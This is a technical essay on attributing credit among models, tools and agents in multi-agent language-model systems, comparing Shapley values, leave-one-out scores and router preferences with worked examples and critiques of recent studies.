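As Armstrong notes, the two measures disagree about the top tool in the case of GLM-5.1, but the Shapley values of the top two tools differ by only 0.03, or three problems in a hundred. The measures disagree more about the lower-ranked tools. Qwen3-Coder-480B has a mass of 0.04 and a clearly positive Shapley value, while the two smallest tools have masses of 0.15 and negative Shapley values.

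### How a tool gets a negative Shapley value

In the any-solver game, no component can have a negative value, because adding a model never removes a correct answer. In the tool study, however, the driver picks only one tool, so a weak tool can lower the score if the driver picks it instead of a better one.

Suppose a menu can include four good tools, each solving 60% of problems, and one weak tool that solves 20%. The driver can't tell them apart and picks at random. The table shows the effect of adding the weak tool to a menu.

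| Good tools on the menu | Score before | Score after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 20 | +20 |
| 1 | 60 | 40 | −20 |
| 2 | 60 | 46.7 | −13.3 |
| 3 | 60 | 50 | −10 |
| 4 | 60 | 52 | −8 |

Each menu size has the same total weight, so the weak tool's Shapley value is the average of the five changes, −6.3 points. If the driver always picked a good tool when one was available, the last four changes would be zero and the same tool's value would be +4 points.

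A negative value therefore means that having the tool on the menu lowers the score on average, not that the tool's answers are worse than no answer. Much of that drop may come from small menus that the driver is never given in normal use, so removing the tool from the full menu might change the score very little.

Components can have negative Shapley values even when nothing chooses among them. *More Is Not Always Better* (Liu, 2026) tested all 32 combinations of five additions to a language model agent based on Llama-3.1-8B. Most of the additions were instructions in the prompt, and all the additions in a combination applied at once. The table gives their Shapley values on GSM8K and on HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several documents.

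| Addition | HotpotQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Tool use | +0.177 | +0.194 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | +0.028 | +0.023 |
| Reflection on its own answers | +0.004 | +0.065 |
| Memory | −0.016 | +0.015 |
| Planning | −0.029 | −0.057 |

The 95% confidence interval for planning on HotpotQA ran from −0.055 to −0.003, so the evidence that planning hurt is fairly good but not overwhelming. In ten repeated runs, the agent with tool use alone averaged 0.233 on HotpotQA, compared with 0.177 for the agent with all five additions. With only 100 questions for each combination, the small values in the table could easily have the wrong sign.

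Some scoring methods would hide a harmful tool. *AgentSHAP* (2025) estimates Shapley values for an agent's tools by comparing each answer with the one the agent gives when it has every tool, so the full set of tools gets the highest possible score by definition. A tool that leads the agent to a wrong answer can get a positive value, because removing it makes the new answer less similar to that wrong answer.

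### How reliable is the tool study?

The tool study has some of the most direct evidence available on this question, but it has several weaknesses.

With 100 problems, a score near 50% has a standard error of five percentage points. Comparisons between menus are more precise because all the menus use the same problems. Even so, a difference of 0.03 between two Shapley values is too small to show which tool is better. Resampling the problems, as described earlier, would show how often the order changes.

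Rankings of five items are also very coarse. They contain only ten pairs, so swapping two neighbours changes the correlation by 0.2. The correlation between two unrelated five-item rankings has a standard deviation of 0.41. Among 35 such comparisons, at least one correlation would be −0.80 or lower about three times in four, and at least one would be a perfect +1.00 about one time in four. The wide range that Armstrong found is therefore not remarkable in itself.

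By the same calculation, the difference between the averages of a group of 9 and a group of 26 would have a standard error of 0.16 if all the rankings were unrelated. The observed difference of 0.21 is only 1.3 times as large. The pairings also share drivers, tools and benchmarks, so they provide less evidence than 35 independent experiments. Armstrong fairly calls the difference descriptive. The low overall agreement is better supported than the claim that agreement improves when the driver finds the best tool.

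Another problem is that the masses do not directly measure what the drivers preferred. GLM-5.1 has no stored routing weights, so Armstrong replayed its record of calls through a separate tree of routers, which had not chosen any of the tools. DeepSeek-V3.2 could therefore get 69% of the calls but a mass of only 0.36.

The update rule explains part of the gap. Suppose a record contains two tools that each succeed 60% of the time, and 69% of the calls go to the first. Each failure of the first tool moves weight to the second, so replaying the record brings the first tool's weight to about 0.69 × 0.6 + 0.31 × 0.4 = 0.54. In a tree, multiplying by the weight of the tool's group lowers this value further.

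The shape of the tree also affects how much mass each tool receives. Armstrong put the three mixture-of-experts models in one group and the other two tools in a second group. Suppose a router of this shape had three tools with an 80% success rate in the first group and two with a 75% success rate in the second. Its weights would settle with a mass of 0.185 on each of the better tools and 0.222 on each of the worse ones, because fewer tools share the second group's weight. When Armstrong put all five tools in one group, the difference between the two averages fell from 0.21 to 0.16.

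The equal masses of 0.15 for GLM-5.1's two smallest tools may have a similar cause. Routers start with equal weights, so two tools that a driver rarely called would still split their group's weight evenly. For a driver without stored weights, the share of calls is a simpler and more direct measure of preference.

Finally, the driver's choices affect both sides of the comparison, because they determine the masses and the score of every menu with more than one tool. This is why Qwen2.5-14B has a Shapley value of −0.11 with GLM-5.1 as the driver and −0.03 with Qwen3.6 on the same benchmark. The Shapley values measure each tool's worth to a particular driver, which is useful for deciding what to put on that driver's menu.

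The same data are also enough to calculate Shapley values for the any-solver game, which represents a driver that always picks a successful tool if there is one. This calculation needs only the results from the five single-tool menus, where the driver has nothing to choose. Comparing the two sets of values would show how much each tool gains or loses because of the driver's judgement.

### An auction among four agents

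*Scaling Small Agents Through Strategy Auctions* (Alazraki, Shen and colleagues, 2026) compares selection with Shapley values in a different kind of system, which has four agents based on Qwen3 models with 4, 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters. For each task, every agent writes a short plan, and all the agents score all the plans. Cheaper agents can revise their plans before the final choice, using a memory of earlier auctions. The system picks the plan with the best balance of estimated value and cost, and the agent that wrote it carries out the task.

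Alazraki and colleagues calculated Shapley values by running the system with each group of agents. Agents left out of a group could not submit plans, score them or contribute to the memory. The table gives the agents' percentage shares on coding tasks. The easiest tasks take human experts up to six seconds, and the hardest take between 12.5 minutes and an hour.

| Coding tasks | 4B | 8B | 14B | 32B |
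|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest, without memory | 23.2 | 23.8 | 24.3 | 28.7 |
| Hardest, without memory | 0.0 | 9.6 | 24.6 | 65.8 |
| Easiest, with memory | 26.2 | 24.5 | 23.6 | 25.8 |
| Hardest, with memory | 9.3 | 26.5 | 33.8 | 30.4 |

The smallest agent carried out only 5.3% of coding tasks, but with memory its Shapley shares ranged from 9% to 26% depending on difficulty. Alazraki and colleagues attribute this difference to the agent's other roles, since an agent that rarely wins can still judge plans and add to the memory. Their tests partly support this explanation, because the system performed worse with fewer judges.

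Substitution probably explains much of the rest. On the easiest coding tasks, the smallest agent working alone succeeds about 92% as often as the largest. It therefore gets nearly full credit whenever it joins before the others, even if it would add little once they are all present. An analyst could separate the two explanations by removing an agent from one role at a time.

Without memory, the largest agent had the highest Shapley value at every difficulty level, but it was not always selected most often. This mismatch is partly intentional, because the system takes cost into account and the Shapley values do not. The published selection shares also appear to describe the system with memory, where the 14B agent often had a higher Shapley value than the largest one.

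### Routing mass and gradients

Ghosh, Nath and colleagues (2026) compared routing with a gradient-based measure in *Disentangling Intrinsic Importance from Emergent Structure in Multi-Expert Orchestration*. They trained a router, which they call an orchestrator, to pass each problem through a sequence of language models chosen from a set of ten. Each model had about eight billion parameters, and its weights stayed fixed.

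The orchestrator learns a table of how strongly each model should be followed by each of the others. Ghosh and colleagues define a model's routing mass as the total it receives from the other models in this table, which is different from Armstrong's product of weights. Their second measure is the gradient

$$\mathcal{I}(E_i)=\left\lVert\nabla_{h_i}\log P(E_i\mid x)\right\rVert$$

Here h_i represents the first 30 tokens of model i's answer to problem x, and P is the probability that the orchestrator selects that model. A large gradient means that a small change in the answer would greatly change the model's chance of being selected.

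The first column of results below shows the rank correlation between the two measures at five stages of training. The other columns show how much the routing changed, measured by KL divergence (zero means no change), after removing the model with the highest gradient or the one with the highest routing mass.

| Benchmark | Rank correlation | Change without highest-gradient model | Change without highest-mass model |
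|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.15 to 0.65 | 2.37 | 1.40 |
| GSM8K | 0.38 to 0.47 | 1.38 | 0.11 |
| HumanEval | 0.15 to 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.81 |

Ghosh and colleagues conclude that routing mass is a poor guide to a model's importance. The correlations are too low for one measure to replace the other, but all 15 are positive. With ten models, a correlation has to reach about 0.65 to be statistically significant, and only one did, so the study can't distinguish a moderate relationship from none.

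The removal tests do not consistently favour gradients either. Removing the highest-gradient model caused a larger change than removing the highest-mass model on GSM8K, but a smaller one on HumanEval. Both differences were significant in a paired t-test, while the difference on MMLU was not. Ghosh and colleagues also used a rank-based test, but it could not have given a significant result because its lowest possible p-value with five pairs is 0.0625. The five pairs also come from successive stages of training, so they are not independent.

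The gradient may also be low for a model because the orchestrator is very likely to select it. When a softmax turns scores into probabilities, the gradient of log P with respect to an option's own score is 1 − P, which is 0.1 for a model with a 90% chance of selection and 0.9 for one with a 10% chance. Elsewhere, the paper describes taking the gradient of the score itself, which would avoid this effect, so anyone repeating the analysis should check which version the code uses.

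Some of the ten models were also nearly interchangeable. The paper's list of settings includes three copies of Llama 3.1 8B with the same near-zero temperature, so they should give almost identical answers. Identical copies would get equal Shapley values, but a router can easily learn to favour one of them.

More importantly, neither measure shows whether a model helps solve problems. Ghosh and colleagues say that a high gradient does not mean a model is more accurate, only that it has more influence on the orchestrator's decisions. Their evidence about contribution is that removing the highest-gradient model lowered accuracy by 2.3 points on GSM8K, 5.8 on MMLU and 3.4 on HumanEval. These are leave-one-out scores, and they compare this model with the highest-mass model only on changes in routing. The GSM8K result is also hard to interpret, because the orchestrated system scored about 73%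 before the removal, while several of its models score about 90% alone.

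## Agents that work in sequence

The routers and drivers in the last section mostly gave each task to a single model. Many agent systems instead pass a task through several agents in sequence. For example, a planner breaks it into steps, a solver carries them out, and a checker reviews the result. A coalition's score is harder to define and measure when agents build on each other's messages.

### The same agents in a different order

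Suppose the solver alone solves 50% of tasks. A plan raises this to 70%, but only if the solver reads it before starting. The checker corrects a fifth of the wrong answers, but only if it runs after the solver.

| Order of running | Tasks solved (%) |
|---|---|
| Solver | 50 |
| Planner, solver | 70 |
| Solver, planner | 50 |
| Solver, checker | 60 |
| Checker, solver | 50 |
| Planner, solver, checker | 76 |
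| Checker, solver, planner | 50 |

The coalition of planner and solver scores either 70 or 50, so v has no single value for it. *Game-theoretic Network Centrality* (2018) describes generalised cooperative games, which give a separate value to every ordering of every coalition. The Shapley value can be extended to such games in several ways. *Fast Algorithms for Game-Theoretic Centrality Measures* (2015) explains one by Nowak and Radzik, in which each new player joins at the end of the existing sequence.

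That rule works badly here. A plan that arrives last is useless, so the planner gets zero, while the solver gets 60 and the checker gets 4.3. These add up to 64.3, the average score over all six orders of the three agents, but nobody would ever use most of those orders.

For a fixed pipeline, it is simpler to always run the agents in a coalition in their normal order. Shapley's formula uses joining orders only for averaging, so they need not match the order in which the agents run. The planner then gets 8.7, the solver 63.7 and the checker 3.7, which add up to 76. This doesn't fully work if an orchestrator (an agent that directs the others) decides the order as it goes, because removing one agent can change the order of the rest.

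Even when agents run in a fixed order, removing one changes what the later agents work on. Without the planner, the solver writes different solutions, so the checker receives solutions with different mistakes. The checker adds 10 points without the planner but only 6 with it, although it corrects errors equally well in both cases.

One way to study a later agent without removing any agents is to compare the work before and after its turn. *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (2025) did this for pipelines with a planner, an executor and a critic. It measured how often an agent corrected an error from the previous stage (the repair rate) and how often it spoiled a correct result (the harm rate). Claude Sonnet 4 had a repair rate of 10.01% and a harm rate of 0.25% as the executor, but 3.04% and 1.90% as the critic. These rates show where a pipeline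 gains and loses correct answers, but they don't measure the first agent's contribution, because it has no earlier answer to improve.

### Running the system again

The direct way to get coalition scores is to remove or replace agents, rerun the whole system, and average the results. In *Agents that Matter*, Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026) did this for teams of four to six agents based on GPT-5.4. They used 100 tasks from each benchmark and ran every configuration three times. A team of six has 63 non-empty coalitions, so scoring all of them this way takes 18,900 runs per benchmark. Leave-one-out scores need only the full team and six teams of five, or 2,100 runs.

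Across the datasets tested, leave-one-out scores used between 2.2 and 11.9 times fewer resources than methods that use many coalitions, and identified the key agents equally well. But the test changed only the top-ranked agents in an otherwise complete team, which is close to what a leave-one-out score measures. It therefore does not show that leave-one-out scores would divide credit fairly among agents that can replace each other.

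Three runs per task still leave a lot of noise. In the example, the checker raises the score from 70 to 76. If each run succeeded independently at those rates, the difference would have a standard error of 3.6 points with 300 runs of each version, so the checker's contribution could easily be due to chance.

Removal and replacement also produce different credit scores. Removing an orchestrator usually stops the system, and a common workaround is to score coalitions without it as zero. Lu and colleagues measured how evenly credit was spread, on a scale from 0 (one agent gets everything) to 1 (equal shares). For teams with an orchestrator on PlanCraft, a planning benchmark based on Minecraft, the figure was 0.58 with removal and 0.93 when they swapped an agent's model for GPT-OSS-120B. Replacement is more useful for deciding where to save money because it shows where a better model matters,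 while removal mainly shows which roles the system cannot run without.

On PlanCraft, asking a language model what would have happened without an agent was an unreliable substitute for rerunning the task without that agent. The predictions disagreed with real reruns in 30% to 52% of cases, mostly because the model predicted success where the reduced team failed. A stronger model didn't help, as GPT-5.4 overestimated the reduced teams' scores more than GPT-5-mini did.

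Reusing stored outputs is a safer way to save computation. *HiveMind* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies a stock-trading system in which three analysts report to three agents with different market outlooks, who report to one trader. The method skips coalitions that cannot produce a trade and stores the outputs of earlier agents for reuse.

Running every coalition separately takes 448 agent calls per decision, because each of the seven agents belongs to 64 of the 128 coalitions. If a trade needs at least one agent from each layer, only 49 coalitions can trade. With this method, each analyst then runs once, each outlook agent runs once for each of the seven possible sets of analysts, and the trader runs 49 times. The total is 3 + 21 + 49 = 73 calls, which is 84% fewer and in line with the reduction of over 80% that Xia and colleagues report. The method relies on messages flowing in one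 direction, so it does not suit agents that talk back and forth.

In *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?*, Yang, Mallick and colleagues (2025) propose replaying a recorded run up to the removed agent's first turn and regenerating only what follows. This saves a lot of computation when the removed agent is the checker, which acts late in the run, but none when it is the planner, which acts first.

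### Reading credit from one recorded run

Jiang, Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, avoid reruns altogether. Their method needs one recorded run and a rubric, a list of elements that earn points if they appear in the output. It has five steps:

1. List the scored elements that the output contains, with their points.
2. Trace each element back through the messages. A language model decides whether each piece of content was new, kept from an earlier message, or derived from earlier content.
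3. Assign each of these steps to the agent that performed it, and list the sets of agents that were enough to produce the element.
4. Delete any set that contains a smaller set on the list.
5. Treat the element's points as the value of every coalition that includes at least one remaining set, and calculate the Shapley values.

In one of the paper's examples, agent B finds a key piece of evidence, C rewrites it, and E produces the scored element. Agents A and D add background and a summary that E does not use. E could have worked from B's original or from C's rewrite, so the list contains {B, E} and {B, C, E}. Because B and E are enough without C, Step 4 deletes the larger set and C gets no credit. If the element is worth 10 points, B and E get 5 each.

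Anyone implementing the method should check how the code treats new content, because the formal definition and the worked example differ. The definition creates links only for content with an earlier source. Read literally, it would give B no link and E all 10 points, but the worked example adds a link for B.

Real alternatives remain on the list of supports, as in this medical example. Agent A extracts a patient's signs and symptoms, and B uses them to make a diagnosis and set a dose limit. C reaches the same diagnosis directly from the patient's record, and D writes the prescription. The diagnosis is worth 10 points and has two supports, {A, B} and {C}. The prescription is worth 20 points and needs both the diagnosis and the dose limit. Only B sets the dose limit, using A's output, so the prescription's only support is {A, B, D}.

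| Agent | Diagnosis | Prescription | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.67 | 6.67 | 8.33 |
| B | 1.67 | 6.67 | 8.33 |
| C | 6.67 | 0 | 6.67 |
| D | 0 | 6.67 | 6.67 |

C gets most of the credit for the diagnosis because it can reach it alone, while A and B need each other.

### When the recorded run gives the same answer

Jiang and colleagues prove that their value equals the ordinary Shapley value under three conditions. Whether an element appears must depend only on which agents are present. The recorded run must show every way of producing that element. No message may hide another or depend on the order of the agents.

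A pipeline usually breaks at least one of these conditions. Suppose the solver follows the planner's plan and gets the right answer, but would also have got it without a plan. In the recorded run, the solution was derived from the plan, so planner and solver get half the credit each. Rerunning the solver without the plan would show that the plan wasn't needed, so the solver would get all the credit.

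The main accuracy test used 50 medical cases from HealthBench and three agents that worked independently, so it met the conditions by design. The table compares each method with exact Shapley values computed from all seven non-empty coalitions. The error is the sum of the differences between the method's shares and the exact shares, in rubric points.

| Method | Rank correlation | Error | Calls per case |
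|---|---|---|---|
| All coalitions | 1 | 0 | 95.9 |
| Semantic method | 0.814 | 6.61 | 13.7 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.575 | 15.08 | 54.8 |
| Language model estimates the shares directly | 0.479 | 12.90 | 13.7 |

The semantic method made 85.7% fewer calls than the exhaustive baseline because, by design, one run replaces seven. With four agents, one run replaces 15 and the reduction is 93.3%, but the rank correlation fell to 0.665. The correlation is the main finding, and it is clearly better than those of the two other methods that make few calls. It is weak evidence about agents in sequence, because none of these agents read another's work.

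The exact baseline was itself noisy because a language model scored the rubric. In a sample of 206 rubric items, repeated judgements disagreed for at least one coalition on 22% of the items. Jiang and colleagues reasonably removed such items from the main comparison, but this makes the test easier than ordinary use.

The method also depends on a language model to judge which content supports which. To test these judgements, Jiang and colleagues took 160 links, deleted the supporting content from an agent's input, and ran that agent again. They confirmed 149 of the links. The supported content appeared in 96% of the original replays and in only 2% after the deletion. This is good evidence that the proposed links are real, but the test can't detect links that the model missed.

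The method can miss alternatives, as when two agents both suggested the tropical disease leishmaniasis and it credited only the first. Different language models also produced very different maps of the same runs. When four other models replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro, their maps' links overlapped with its links by 6% to 55%, though their rankings of the agents still correlated with its own at 0.82 to 0.96. The rankings are therefore more trustworthy than the exact shares of credit or the maps.

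A second experiment used five-agent workflows in which the agents did depend on each other. Jiang and colleagues had no exact Shapley values for comparison, so they measured how far the score dropped when they corrupted or removed each agent. The average rank correlation with these drops was 0.87 for strong corruption and 0.81 for removal. The workflows gave agents clearly separate jobs and discouraged later agents from redoing earlier work, which makes agreement more likely.

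Even so, the medical workflow shows a large difference. Each column gives the agents' shares of its total.

| Agent's job | Semantic share | Share of the drop after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Collect the facts of the case | 0.39 | 0.15 |
| Handle formatting and the limits of remote advice | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Assess the risk | 0.38 | 0.05 |
| Recommend the next step | 0.22 | 0.78 |
| Pass the answer on | 0.00 | 0.00 |

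The risk assessment supplied much of the scored content, but removing it did little harm, perhaps because the next agent could assess the risk itself. In another workflow, a final agent that only merged and formatted the others' work got a very low semantic share, but the score fell sharply when Jiang and colleagues corrupted that agent. An agent with a low share can therefore still need protection.

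### Credit as a training reward

If credit shows which agents helped, it might also be used to train them. Usually every agent gets the same reward when the team succeeds, so training reinforces an agent that did nothing useful as much as the one that found the answer.

*Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) introduces SHARP, a training method for a planner that hands subtasks to workers with tools. One model, Qwen3-8B in the main test, plays every role. The reward for worker m is

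$$R_m=0.9\,A+0.9\,(A-A_{-m})+0.1\,T_m$$

where A is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise, A₋ₘ is the same score with the worker's output hidden, and T_m measures whether its tool calls were valid. The planner's credit is proportional to the average of its workers' credits, with negative ones counted as zero.

SHARP's middle term is a leave-one-out score, even though the "S" in its name stands for Shapley. If two workers find the same crucial fact, both therefore get zero credit from this term. After training, about 13% of worker calls had positive credit and 4% had negative credit. The remaining 83% made no difference individually, but the score can't distinguish useless calls from duplicated useful ones.

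The table gives average scores over four question-answering benchmarks. All the systems use Qwen3-8B.

| System | Average score |
|---|---|
| Single agent, untrained | 24.77 |
| Single agent, trained | 27.89 |
| Planner and workers, untrained | 26.34 |
| CARD | 28.15 |
| COA | 28.90 |
| MATPO (same reward for every agent) | 30.81 |
| SHARP | 32.56 |

The paper's headline gains are 23.66% over single agents and 14.05% over multi-agent systems. These are relative gains over the average scores of two single-agent systems and four multi-agent systems, and each average includes an untrained system. The most informative comparison is with MATPO, which SHARP beats by 1.75 points, or 5.7%. More than half of that gain comes from MuSiQue, the only one of the four benchmarks used in training, where SHARP scored 50.76 and MATPO 47.00 on 200 test questions. On FRAMES, the gain was only 0.19 points.

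Computing credit for every worker raised the time per training batch from 684 to 1,345 seconds, but the trained system used about 9% fewer tokens per question. The results suggest that individual credit helps a little. They do not show whether using the extra time for additional ordinary training would have helped as much, or whether true Shapley values would do better.

Errors in the score also carry over into any reward of this kind. In one example of a "harmful" worker, the system was asked which party held the governorship of Virginia in 1781. The worker correctly reported that no formal parties existed yet, and the system answered accordingly. With the worker's output hidden, the system answered "Democratic-Republican", which the benchmark counted as right. The worker therefore received negative credit for a correct report.

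Yang and colleagues propose rewarding agents in successful runs with their full Shapley values and dividing each agent's reward among its messages. For failed runs, their method finds the first error and rewards later attempts to repair it. The proposal is theoretical, with no experiments. They argue that an agent gains almost nothing by duplicating another's work, which is true if it copies the other agent's message, because it has nothing to copy when that agent is absent. But two agents that can each do the same job alone share the credit equally, so Shapley values would still reward the duplication.

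### When equal credit works better

The best-known warning against such rewards in this area may only reflect how they were tested. In *AEL*, Xu, Han and colleagues (2026) built an agent that manages a portfolio of ten shares. Its language model stays fixed, while the agent learns from results which way of retrieving past experience works best. The main version uses uniform credit, meaning the whole outcome serves as the reward.

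They compared this with factored credit, which divides the outcome among the planner, the tools and the memory. Half of that credit is a Shapley value computed from all eight coalitions of the three components, and the rest comes from the record of the run and from replacing one component at a time. A third version has a language model assign the credit. The measure of success is the Sharpe ratio, the average return divided by its volatility.

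| Credit rule | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|
| Uniform | 2.13 |
| Assigned by a language model | 1.49 |
| Factored, half of it Shapley | 1.04 |

Xu and colleagues conclude that the more elaborate rules add noise. That is plausible, but in this configuration only the memory policy learns, while the planner and tools stay fixed, so dividing credit among the three has little benefit. The reward also gives equal weight to the credit and the overall outcome, and Shapley values make up only a quarter of the total reward.

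The figures are uncertain. According to an appendix, the Sharpe ratios fell to −0.07 for factored credit and −0.53 for the language model's version after the team fixed bugs in the credit code. These ratios do not match the table. Before the fixes, uniform credit led factored credit by 1.96 to 1.51, and one of the five random seeds accounted for about three quarters of that lead.

The test period was also only 28 episodes long. If each episode is one trading interval, as the description of the warm-up period suggests, an annualised Sharpe ratio from so few returns has a standard error of about 6. All five seeds traded over the same period, so averaging their results does not remove this error. Comparing two rules over the same period is more precise, but the ranking could easily change in another month.

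## Finding the cause of a disagreement and deciding what to do

Suppose a system can send each task to one of three models, D1, D2 or E. On a test of 100 problems, D1 and D2 solve the same 80, and E solves only the other 20. Four measurements of this system give very different numbers.

| Measurement | D1 | D2 | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| Leave-one-out score | 0 | 0 | 20 |
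| Tasks sent by a router that ignores the input | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Tasks sent by a router that reads the input | 80 | 0 | 20 |

The first two rows come from the any-solver game described earlier, so D1 and D2 split the credit for their 80 problems.

The third row follows from Armstrong's update rule, which moves weight towards options that succeed. A router that cannot tell the problems apart observes success rates of 80%, 80% and 20%. Armstrong proves that the rule drops every option whose success rate p is at or below a threshold τ, where

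$$\sum_i \max(p_i-\tau,\,0)=1-\tau$$

Here 2 × (0.8 − τ) = 1 − τ, so τ is 0.6. E would have to solve more than 60% of the problems to keep any weight. The router ends up giving weight only to D1 and D2, and the system solves 80 problems.

A router that reads the input can keep separate weights for each kind of problem. It then learns to send E its 20 problems, and the system solves all 100. On the other 80, D1 and D2 never fail, so no failures move their weights back towards an equal split. Each success adds weight to whichever of the two the router happened to pick, and it eventually uses only one of them. The table shows it settling on D1, but it could just as easily have been D2. A router's preferences can therefore disagree with the Shapley values even when the system solves every problem.

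### One number for each decision

| Decision | Number to use | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Drop a duplicate | Leave-one-out score, recalculated after each deletion | Drop D1 or D2 at no loss. The other's score then rises from 0 to 80. |
| Keep a specialist | Leave-one-out score | Keep E, because dropping it loses 20 problems. |
| Retrain the router | The best achievable score minus the router's score | Retraining could gain 20 problems if the router ignores the input, and none if it already reads it. |
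| Pay contributors | Shapley value | Pay D1, D2 and E in the ratio 40 : 40 : 20. |

The leave-one-out score for E has to come from a system that can use E. With the router that ignores the input, the system solves 80 problems with or without E. An engineer who ran only that test would delete the one model that could raise the total to 100.

The payments also need thought, because Shapley values give credit for duplicated work. If D2's owner had copied D1, the buyer might reasonably drop D2 and pay D1's owner for all 80 problems.

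The routing record can be the best guide to repairs. Lovett, Lim and Vosoughi (2026), in *Game-Theoretic Data Allocation for Expert Specialization and Routing*, trained seven adapters, which are small sets of extra weights, for one language model. A fixed rule gave each adapter a share of every prompt. The training data included unsafe answers, and the model complied with 51% of the harmful requests in HarmBench, a safety test. The routing record showed that 94% of these requests went mainly to one adapter. Retraining only that adapter on safe answers cut the compliance rate to 2%, with little effect on the model's ability to follow instructions. Training a different adapter on the same safe answers changed nothing, which confirms that the routing record was the right basis for choosing which adapter to retrain.

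### How much does the disagreement cost?

Before looking for a cause, it is worth measuring how much the router's choices lose. The regret on a task is the best score that any component would have achieved minus the score of the component the router chose:

$$R_t=\max_i s_{it}-s_{r(t),t}$$

Here s_it is the score of component i on task t, and r(t) is the router's choice. *A Persistent State for Auditable Mixture-of-Experts Routing* (2026) uses a measure of this kind after testing each candidate in turn. It also reports how often the top choice was right, counting any candidate tied for best as correct.

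Suppose an answer key broke the ties in the example by listing D1 as the right choice for 40 of the shared problems and D2 for the other 40. The router that reads the input would then agree with the key on only 60 of the 100 problems, although its regret is zero.

Liang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond One-Size-Fits-All*, found the same effect in a trained router. For each image and question, the router either keeps the whole image or chooses one of four ways to discard parts of it to save computation. In 28.9% of the cases where the router differed from the best choice on record, its choice did equally well. Cases where the best option led the runner-up by more than 0.03 made up 40.9% of the disagreements but caused 63.5% of the regret. Cases with a smaller lead caused the other 36.5%, because the router sometimes picked an option much worse than the top two.

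An experiment by Lovett and colleagues shows that agreement can reveal little about how adapters were trained. They trained their adapters in several ways, using the same rule to divide the prompts among them. In one version, every adapter learned from every prompt in proportion to its share. In another, each prompt trained only one adapter, drawn at random with the shares as probabilities. The rule gave the largest share to the best adapter for 70.5% of test prompts in the first version and 70.6% in the second.

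The first version's loss was 0.069 lower than that of a single adapter trained on the pooled data, while the second version's was 0.016 higher. This difference of 0.085 means the second version gives a typical token about 8% less probability than the first. Agreement measures how often the router picks the best adapter, but not how good that adapter is or how much a wrong choice raises the loss.

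This experiment changed the adapters as well as the routing, so it does not show that two routers with equal agreement would perform differently on the same components. Lovett and colleagues also compared seven routing rules on one fixed set of adapters. When each rule had to pick a single adapter, rules with higher agreement always had lower losses. When the rules could blend several adapters, the rule with the highest agreement, 84.6%, had the sixth-lowest loss of the seven. Agreement is therefore a reasonable target for a router that picks one of several fixed components, but a poor one when the components are still training or the router mixes their outputs.

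### Seven causes and their tests

If the regret is large, or if the Shapley ranking is about to determine a payment or a deletion, the next step is to find out why the two rankings differ. The difference can have several causes at once. The first two tests are usually the easiest because they can often use stored results.

| Possible cause | Test | Evidence for this cause |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling noise | Repeat both measurements with new random seeds | The rankings change from run to run |
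| Too little exploration | Count how often the router tried each component | Components with little weight have had few trials |
| Redundancy | Remove components in pairs | Losing both costs more than the two single losses added together |
| Dependence on the input | Calculate values for each type of problem | Different components lead on different types |
| Different objectives | Put price or speed into the score | The Shapley ranking moves towards the router's |
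| Artefacts of removal | Change the removal rule | Ranks or signs change |
| A router that is wrong | Force the alternative on the same tasks and score it | The alternative does better |

### Noise and too few trials

Noise can make components look like specialists when they are not. In *Oracle Gaps in Reliability Coverage*, Cakiroglu, Dalkilic and Kurban (2026) trained five copies of a vision-language model that differed only in their random seeds. Each copy answered 240 geometry problems 16 times, and it covered a problem if at least 10% of its answers to that problem were right. Choosing the best copy for each problem in hindsight covered 11.3 percentage points more problems than the best single copy did, which looks like a strong argument for a router.

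To see how much of this gap was luck, they pooled the 80 answers to each problem and randomly reassigned them among the five copies, repeating this 2,000 times. The average gap was still 9.6 points, even though no copy can have a speciality in the shuffled data. They also chose the best copy using half of the answers and scored it on the other half, which reduced the gap to 2.0 points. None of the routers they trained produced a detectable gain.

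The shuffling test can also miss real differences. In simulations, it detected a true gap of about 5 points only half the time with 16 answers per problem, and 90% of the time with 64. An analyst can run the test on any set of models or tools that have answered each problem several times, and it takes far less work than retraining a router.

A router's low rating of a component may also be based on very few trials. A model like E, which solves 20% of problems, has an 11% chance of failing ten times in a row and about a 0.1% chance of failing 30 times in a row. For routers in a tree, Armstrong recommends counting the tasks that have passed through each point. In his test with 18 models and 880 problems, the average model received 49 tasks, and the models that the router chose less often would have received fewer.

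If the counts are low, the router can send each component a fixed number of randomly chosen tasks and learn from the results. This would not help E in the example, because its success rate stays below the 60% threshold however often the router tries it. When a component has had plenty of trials and still has no weight, something other than a lack of trials is the cause.

### Duplicates and specialists

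The system solves 80 fewer problems when D1 and D2 are removed together, so removing pairs reveals redundancy that single removals miss, as they did in the expert audit. Ten components form 45 pairs, so testing every pair is practical for small systems. The test fails if the system has three copies of the same model, because one copy always remains. Scoring each component alone and checking which problems it solves would expose all three.

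Once the duplicates are known, their shares should be added before the comparison. D1 and D2 have a combined Shapley value of 80, and the router that reads the input sends them 80 tasks, which removes that disagreement. The router that ignores the input sends them all 100 tasks, which leaves a real disagreement about E.

Separating the problems by type explains the disagreement. On the first 80 problems, the Shapley values are 40, 40 and 0, and on the other 20 they are 0, 0 and 20. The router makes the same choices on both types, and all of its regret comes from the second type.

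A router can use such a difference only if it can recognise the type of question before anyone knows the answer. A type defined by subject or language may be suitable, but "problems that D1 fails" is not. Cakiroglu and colleagues tested both situations. When they made a visible feature of each problem determine which copy was best, a router recovered 7.9 of the 14.6 available points. When they combined their five copies with five from a smaller model, they found real differences among the ten with their test, but no router gained anything from them.

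They also give a useful break-even formula. Call a problem contested if some components succeed on it and others fail. A router beats the best single component only if

$$\text{error rate on contested problems}<\frac{\text{best possible gain}}{\text{share of problems contested}}$$

For the five copies, the apparent gain was 11.3 points and 23.3% of problems were contested, so a router would have had to choose correctly on more than 51.8% of the contested problems. In the example with D1, D2 and E, every problem is contested and the possible gain is 20 points, so the router must be right more than 80% of the time to do better than using D1 for everything.

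### Price, speed and other objectives

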